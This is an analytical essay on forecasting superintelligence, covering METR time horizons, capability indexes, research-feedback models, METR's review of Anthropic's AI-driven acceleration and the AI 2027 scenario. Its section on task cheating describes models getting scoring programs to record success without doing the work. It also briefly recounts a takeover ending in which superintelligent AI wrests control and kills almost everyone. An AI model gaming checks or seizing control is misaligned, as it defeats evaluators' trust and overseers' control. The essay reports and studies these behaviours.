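Todd made his two benchmark forecasts as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and most of the other panellists expected even lower scores. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that, early in a benchmark's life, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%. Anyone who doubted the faster trend would have forecast too low on mathematics,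 programming and time horizons alike, so the rows for these are closer to one large surprise than to several independent ones.

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need several years to confirm it. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

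*AI 2027* is a harder test because it predicted a whole sequence of events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also created the scenario, found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

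The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the AI Futures Project averaged within categories first. A plain average of the 15 gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. The score for time horizons is either 1.04 or 0.66, depending on whether it is based on the project's original model or a graph it had published with an error. By October 2026 Todd put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, citing the project's August update. Progress on most measures in 2025 was slower than the scenario had predicted, but in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

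Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better, and that company heads were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that if a company head said something would happen within six months, it happened in six to 18 months. But his comparison covers only 18 months, when progress was fast, so it favours people who always expect fast progress, whatever their reasons. Such people did less well in the first half of 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had seen reasonably good arguments that models would complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by that August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that progress had been only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

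### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

In a March 2025 blog post about its policy advice to the White House, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. In an earlier essay, Amodei had described such AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, able to work alone for days or weeks, and able to run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In the advice itself, Anthropic wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". This weaker claim can't be tested, because it would not be disproved if the systems arrived later, but the blog post's forecast can.

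Greenblatt turned the stronger version into a test in late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He reasoned that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- carry out AI research and development with essentially no human help;
- do nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory in most fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

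If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the forecast is wrong. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, while his own estimate was 6%.

Rather than wait until 2027 for an answer, he worked out what would have to happen first. He compressed the schedule in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length, so that powerful AI would finish training in March 2027.

| Date | Speed-up for research engineers | Work that AI can do |
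|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | All or nearly all AI research and development |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look roughly like the first row. He based this mainly on the trend in time horizons, which implied that models would complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. METR's result for Mythos passed that mark in May.

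By autumn 2026 Anthropic was ahead of the schedule on one measure, its staff's own estimates of their productivity. Those using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That is more than double the September figure in the table, but it comes from informal polls and interviews, and people judge their own productivity poorly. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is better evidence. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

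AI was well behind the schedule in working independently. METR learned that the gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers, not from AI working alone. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. AI is therefore unlikely to do nearly all research engineering by the end of December, as the schedule requires.

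Anthropic's forecast has not failed yet, but it probably will. Lifland and colleagues, who now expect very rapid progress, give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027, six months after Greenblatt's deadline. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, confirmed the company's forecast in September 2025. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that by October 2026 he thought full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, his earlier estimate. That capability is close to the first item on Greenblatt's list, and his earlier estimate placed it after the deadline.

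Greenblatt's 6% may also have been too low. He had said he would raise it to about 15% if AI kept to the schedule through June 2026. Missing the date would not show that Anthropic's 50% was unreasonable, because half of well-judged 50% forecasts turn out wrong. If a system met the definition in 2028, Anthropic's date would also be more accurate than those of most groups in the previous section's table.

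### From benchmarks to superintelligence

People who accurately predict next year's benchmarks can still be wrong about superintelligence. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views about the risks to humanity by 2100. In a summary written with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, while the AI experts gave 9%. The experts have been more accurate on AI benchmarks so far, but only five of them answered the AGI question.

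Benchmarks also leave out much of what superintelligence requires. The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings show AI research becoming more automated but don't show what would follow. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that this would quickly produce expertise in other fields, where AI may have to collect data from the outside world. A forecaster could predict every programming benchmark correctly and still be wrong about how quickly AI would gain that expertise. Benchmarks may also become less useful for scoring forecasts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

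Longer-range models can go wrong because of a single input. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built an influential model of when there would be enough computing power for transformative AI, and her median was 2050. A later review, which a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing. But she had assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the reviewer puts the real figure at 200%. Over five years, that would raise efficiency by a factor of about 240 instead of about 4. Cotra had said she was least sure of this input, and by 2022 she had changed her median to 2040.

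The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead explained the first of the earlier shifts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). Their reasons included a new version of METR's tests and results for three new models. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4. He had also thought AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years to take over programming, but he lowered this to one year because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

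In a simplified calculation, these two changes move the predicted date nearly two years earlier, and part of that shift comes from one person's impression of one model. A working year is about 2,000 hours. Starting from a three-hour horizon, reaching three working years takes about 11 doublings, or 60 months at the old rate. Reaching one working year takes about 9.4 doublings, or 38 months at the new rate. The project's own model is more complicated, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know which time horizon corresponds to full automation of programming, or whether any finite one does.

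The November change followed a single report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Forecasters reasonably changed their minds in response, but a few disappointing models in early 2027 could make their predicted dates later by a year or more.

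## What do the measured trends imply if they continue?

Many of the earlier predicted dates come at least partly from extrapolation. A forecaster measures some ability of AI models over several years, fits a curve to the results, and extends it to a level that would count as superintelligence. The ability may stop following the curve, and even if it doesn't, the date depends on which level the forecaster chooses.

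Most of these curves describe steady doubling, so the calculation is short:

arrival date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(target level ÷ current level).

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go. A quantity that has to grow 125-fold needs about seven, because 2⁷ is 128.

### How METR builds a time horizon

Forecasters most often extend the trend in METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian, explains the method and reanalyses the data. The current version has 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, each with instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays software engineers to attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and averages the times of the successful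 attempts. For 29% of the tasks it could not get usable times, so it relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts each task several times on its own, and how long it takes does not matter.

METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the left side is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). In METR's first results, this factor was roughly five, which implies a β of about 0.6.

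With that slope, a model whose 50% horizon is 16 hours would complete about 92% of one-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks, and between 1% and 2% of tasks that take a person a working year. Success therefore declines gradually as tasks get longer, and a model can still fail at tasks much shorter than its horizon.

### The series and its doubling times

The figures below come from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

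| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

From GPT-4 to Mythos, the horizon grew 240-fold in three years, doubling about every four and a half months. Published doubling times differ mainly because they cover different years. METR's first estimate was seven months, for models from 2019 to 2025. After enlarging the task suite in January 2026, METR (2026) calculated 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* uses the same update to estimate a doubling time of four months across 2024 and 2025, or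 three months in 2025 alone.

Results from early 2026 were evidence against a seven-month doubling time. In January, Cotra calculated that it implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she guessed 24 hours to allow for a faster trend. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Mythos reached at least 16 by March. The results are too noisy to show whether the doubling time is closer to three months or four.

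*METR Time Horizons* nevertheless predicts a return to a seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies sped up progress by expanding reinforcement learning from a small share of their computing budgets, and that they can't keep multiplying that share once it is large. One commenter adds that the 80% horizon already seems to have returned to its earlier slope after a burst of rapid growth. METR's original chart can't show whether growth has slowed, because its last point was Mythos, added in May 2026. Kinniment and colleagues published an update on 20 November that uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially in the update.

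### Epoch's capabilities index

The research group Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks into a capabilities index that gives each model one score, using a statistical method that jointly estimates the benchmarks' difficulty and the models' capability. Since late 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, and OpenAI's in-house version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

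A point on the index has no everyday meaning, and no particular score marks superintelligence, so forecasters convert scores into time horizons. As a rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, a gain of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and a gain of 16.4 points a year means it doubles every 3.7 months.

This agreement is weaker support for the four-month rate than it looks, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured. The conversion can also be inaccurate. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used Anthropic's version of the index to predict an 80% horizon of around six hours for Mythos, but METR measured 3.1 hours, about one doubling less.

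Both measures also depend heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found its clearest evidence of faster progress in metrics concentrated in those subjects, where companies have focused their training and programs can easily check answers. It warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no scale of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. If so, whether progress looks exponential depends on the measure chosen. A trend can still be regular enough to extend, but there is less reason to expect it to stay regular than for a physical quantity.

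### From 16 hours to a working year

A working year of 2,000 hours is a common target. Mythos's 50% horizon of 16 hours would have to grow 125-fold (2,000 ÷ 16) to reach it, which is about seven doublings. Its 80% horizon would need a little over nine, as in the earlier calculation with Kokotajlo's estimates. The table counts from March 2026 and assumes both horizons grow at the same rate.

| Doubling time | Models it is fitted to | Year-long tasks at 50% success | Year-long tasks at 80% success |
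|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2024 onwards | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 4 months | 2024 and 2025 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2029 |
| About 7 months | 2019 to 2025 | Early 2030 | Summer 2031 |

If horizons double every four months until the end of 2026 and every seven months afterwards, AI will reach 50% success on year-long tasks in the second half of 2029. Raising the target from one working year to ten adds only 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the four-month rate.

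Growth could also be faster than exponential. Todd reports that many people expect this, because a model that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The seventh would then finish after 21 months, at the end of 2027. An endless series of doublings would take only 40 months in total, so the formula would give an infinite horizon in July 2029. A commenter on Todd's article doubts that skill carries over to longer projects in this way, because junior developers who become good at projects lasting a few weeks don't automatically become as good as senior ones at guiding a large project over several years.

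These dates are for long software tasks, not for superintelligence. A model with a 2,000-hour horizon would complete half of the software projects that take a skilled engineer a year. Competent engineers can already do that work, and the model might still be poor at law or management. Time horizons also can't measure superhuman ability, because a task that nobody can finish has no human completion time. Forecasters get from year-long software tasks to superintelligence by assuming that such a model could do most AI research, and that this research would soon produce systems better than people at everything else.

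*METR Time Horizons* projects time horizons of about six months in early 2028 if the current pace lasts through 2027. That would probably let companies do their research about twice as fast, and models would then pass human level in 2028 or 2029. Todd thinks that if the trend continued, it would probably lead to something like AGI and an intelligence explosion within three or four years of spring 2026. Both estimates also assume that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, slows progress first.

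### Few long tasks, and models that cheat

Estimates for the newest models depend on very few tasks. In METR's January 2026 suite, 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of these. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee explains that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite, so few tasks were left to set an upper limit on its ability.

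However, the projected date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point. With a four-month doubling time, starting anywhere in Mythos's confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours gives a date for year-long tasks between December 2027 and about November 2028. Changing the doubling time from 89 days to seven months moves the date by more than two years.

The doubling time also changes less under reanalysis than the horizons do. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which is equivalent to about five months of progress if they double every four months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that stronger engineers had tended to take on METR's harder tasks. If they did, the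 recorded times for long tasks are too short, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through much of this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so trends fitted to data that include 2023 and 2024 may overstate future growth on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

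The estimated horizon depends on how cheating is counted. A model cheats when it gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the task as intended, and METR changed or removed some tasks that made this easy. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks of 20 hours each, completes eight as intended, cheats on four and fails the other eight. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR discards those attempts. The 50% horizon is then below, above or exactly 20 hours, respectively. With a β of 0.6, the highest estimate is about 2.6 times the lowest. Evaluations can also treat legitimate behaviour as cheating. Metavert describes some that penalised models for aiming at a score the instructions had told them to reach.

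### Clean tasks and real research work

Software tasks with an automatic scorer are unusually well structured. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. METR's original study found much lower performance on less structured tasks. METR said when announcing the study that it was unclear how the rapid growth corresponded to real-world impact.

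In the November update, METR tested models on some of this untidy work by asking them to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. They did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but these ratings don't provide a doubling time.

AI companies have begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at their employees' real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run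 finished models.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. He calculates that models reach 80% success on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear or impossible assignments and faulty tools. Horizons converted from Epoch's index are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's, and the horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

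A large part of the gap may come from how people estimate task lengths. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume specialists, the remaining gap is only three- or fourfold. He also accepts that if doubling continues steadily, seven doublings would close even a 100-fold gap, which would take a little over two years at four months each. A large gap between performance on benchmarks and at real work would therefore delay the forecast but not refute it.

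Slow growth would be a more serious problem. OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough check if we use METR's type of curve and the midpoint of each range of task lengths.

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time | Year-long tasks, if this continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | Late 2030 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | Around 2047 |

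The same data therefore support both sides. At 50% success, the length of real research tasks that models can complete is growing nearly as fast as in METR's trend, from a lower starting point. At 80%, Naam is right that there has been little growth. The 80% figures are less certain, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than the two-hour minimum. They are also affected more by tasks that no model could complete. If one assignment in ten is impossible as written, a model needs 89% success on the others to reach 80% overall.

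Seven months is also a short period. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate as models improved. The figures understate progress if researchers handed over harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they learned to pick tasks that suit the agents.

Which row matters more depends on how hard the work is to check. When a program can test the result quickly, a model that succeeds half the time is very useful, because someone can run it several times and keep an attempt that works. Research often lacks such a test. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work the agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. An AI system doing research alone for a year would have to find those mistakes itself. The slow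 growth at 80% is therefore a better reason to doubt the 2027 and 2028 dates than the size of the gap is.

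## Could AI systems doing AI research bring it sooner?

Extending a trend assumes that its causes will continue unchanged. AI progress has come mainly from human researchers and more chips, but AI models now do a growing share of the research. If their help speeds up the research, better models will arrive sooner and speed it up further, and superintelligence could come before the dates that steady doubling implies. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on this feedback, and it works only if machines get better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find.

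### The feedback equation

The researcher Tom Davidson and others who model this feedback use an equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β).

Here A is the level of AI software, meaning the capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The growth rate is a percentage, such as 50% a year.

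The exponent λ determines how much adding researchers who work in parallel speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Making each researcher faster avoids this loss, since someone who works twice as fast has nobody new to coordinate with. With a λ of 0.5, doubling everyone's speed therefore helps as much as having four times as many researchers.

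The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and software has become four times as good, the same team now improves it at half the earlier rate. Companies can offset this by hiring. Suppose research labour doubles every two years and software becomes twice as good every year. If both rates hold steady, λ must be twice β, but these rates alone don't determine the value of either.

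Now suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ exceeds β and falls if β exceeds λ. The table assumes that λ is 0.5 and that the first doubling of A takes six months.

| β | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take |
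|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13% shorter | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0.5 | The same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 15% longer | 21 months | 121 months |

Small differences in β therefore determine whether a thousandfold improvement takes three years or ten. In the first row, infinitely many doublings would be complete after 46 months, which is impossible in any real process. At some point the easy improvements run out and β rises, so the equation is more reliable for how an explosion would start than for how far it would go.

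Davidson and others call the self-sustaining case a software-only singularity, because it needs no additional chips. In the equation, it occurs roughly when λ exceeds β. One of Davidson's simpler models, which Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast, predicts superintelligence in about a year if such a singularity occurs.

### Work that AI does not speed up

The equation treats research labour as a single quantity, but AI helps with some kinds of work much more than others. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80% of the work 12 times faster but doesn't speed up the rest. The 80 days shrink to 6.7 and the other 20 remain, so the project takes 26.7 days and runs 3.75 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, which is only five times faster.

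Researchers can therefore report enormous gains on the tasks they give to AI while their company speeds up much less. If AI made about 55% of the work 12 times faster and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would run about twice as fast.

This limit is less strict than it looks, partly because researchers can change how they work and do more of whatever has become easy. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, quotes an Anthropic researcher who says some promising discoveries happened because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The slow part of the work can also shrink as models improve. If AI made 95% rather than 80% of the project 12 times faster, the whole project would run 7.7 times faster.

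Running experiments may be the hardest part of AI research to speed up. Researchers usually have to train models to test an idea, and an AI system that thinks faster doesn't get more chips to train them on. If good thinking can partly replace experiments, more AI labour still helps, but with a lower λ. If it can't, extra labour stops speeding up progress once every chip is busy, even when λ is higher than β. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and a researcher with better judgement learns more from each one. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and the largest models tend to become more expensive to train.

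### METR's investigation of Anthropic

People making these arguments had little evidence from inside AI companies until METR investigated Anthropic. METR's staff worked on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and efficiency gains, staff numbers and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report.

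The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judges that overall progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

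The 1.9 acceleration estimate depends partly on models the public has not seen. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The technical report for Haiku 5.5, a released model, put the acceleration at 1.7 before METR included the newest data. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation.

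Ord offers a version of the single-jump explanation, which Rodriguez calls the strongest objection she has seen. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Ord finds that, after allowing for this, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. METR saw Anthropic's computing records and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That is evidence against Ord's explanation but doesn't refute it, because a company can expand its computing power steadily and still use it in a few large runs.

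A comparison with other companies' models also gives 1.4, as Lorica noted. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests than they had. If it was catching up, some of the acceleration should end when it draws level. Infobae reports that METR also cautions that the index covers work that is easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make doubling that rate less remarkable.

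Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the index is the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR says the withheld evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, and outsiders have to decide how much to trust that. METR had no obvious motive to exaggerate, and its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration.

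### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Some of the public case for this estimate rests on eliminating other explanations. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, because progress sped up in about October 2025, when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. This evidence is suggestive, but companies change many things at once, and a firm that finds AI useful may also reorganise its teams and buy more chips.

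METR regards the staff polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. Employees used emoji reactions on Slack, an office messaging service, to say how much the latest model sped up their own work. The 12-fold gain they reported in October was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. In May, METR (2026) made similar criticisms of Anthropic's February risk report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of its staff survey.

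The rise in the answers may still be informative. If employees exaggerate by the same factor in each poll, a doubling between polls would be real even though both figures were too high. That would suggest that the amount of AI labour is growing quickly, as the feedback argument requires.

Anthropic also estimates that the share of its research Claude carries out from start to finish rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter in August, although people still supervised the work. Todd extrapolated from these figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Claude probably took over the easiest work first, so the rest may take longer.

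### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. The company promises stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development by the time it reaches that threshold. Its statements about the threshold changed several times in four months.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below twofold, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk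 Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In September, the technical report for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. On 5 November, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood relative to its safety policy, according to ETV Bharat.

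Anthropic answered briefly five days later, in a document for its planned stock market listing. It said it had met the threshold, and based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had said in the technical report for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

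The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and it doesn't confirm that AI had doubled the pace of progress by October. Progress can double partly for reasons other than AI. If METR's central estimates are right, AI's contribution was still below a factor of two.

### *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes a leading AI company whose models take over programming and then the rest of AI research, with each generation helping to build the next. In the darker of its two endings, AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027 and people have lost any real chance of controlling their future. By 2030, the AI has killed almost everyone with biological weapons. The scenario illustrates one path and was never the project's median forecast. Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time was 2028.

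The project's later model, the AI Futures Model, simulates the feedback in small steps of time. Each step runs as follows:

1. Human programmers and AI models together produce a certain amount of code.
2. The model combines that code with the available chips to calculate how many experiments the company can run.
3. It multiplies the experiments by research taste, because better researchers choose more useful experiments and learn more from them.
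4. The resulting research effort improves the software, with diminishing returns like those that β describes.
5. Better software and more training compute produce a more capable AI, which programs better and has better taste in the next step.

Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier since the scenario. The forecast that Ord examined had a median of 2030 for top-expert-dominating AI. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. He expected the fastest progress of anyone in his group, but in November all its forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

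#### From METR's figures to a 1.7-fold speed-up

The November forecast first separates AI's contribution from the rest of the acceleration. Causes of faster progress usually multiply, so if progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the change, it makes more sense to use 80% as an exponent. This gives a speed-up from AI of 2^0.8, or 1.74, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use, whereas simple subtraction gives 1.8. Applying the same exponent to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4.

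Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold takes much more than a 1.7-fold gain in each employee's productivity, because progress also depends on chips, and making people faster doesn't supply more of them. In a model by Greenblatt, researchers would have to work about seven times as fast to speed up overall progress 1.6-fold.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model had given a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 a chance of under 4%, so Lifland and colleagues compared the results of several methods.

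| Method | What it assumes or extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff productivity | Employees' reports, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing gain in productivity from each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
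| Davidson's simple model | A software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The filtering runs the model many times with different values for its uncertain inputs and keeps only the runs that match METR's result. A further filter, which requires a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, makes the dates later. Runs that reach 1.7 in November usually rise even more steeply to get there, and this filter removes many of them.

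#### How strong is the forecast for 2027?

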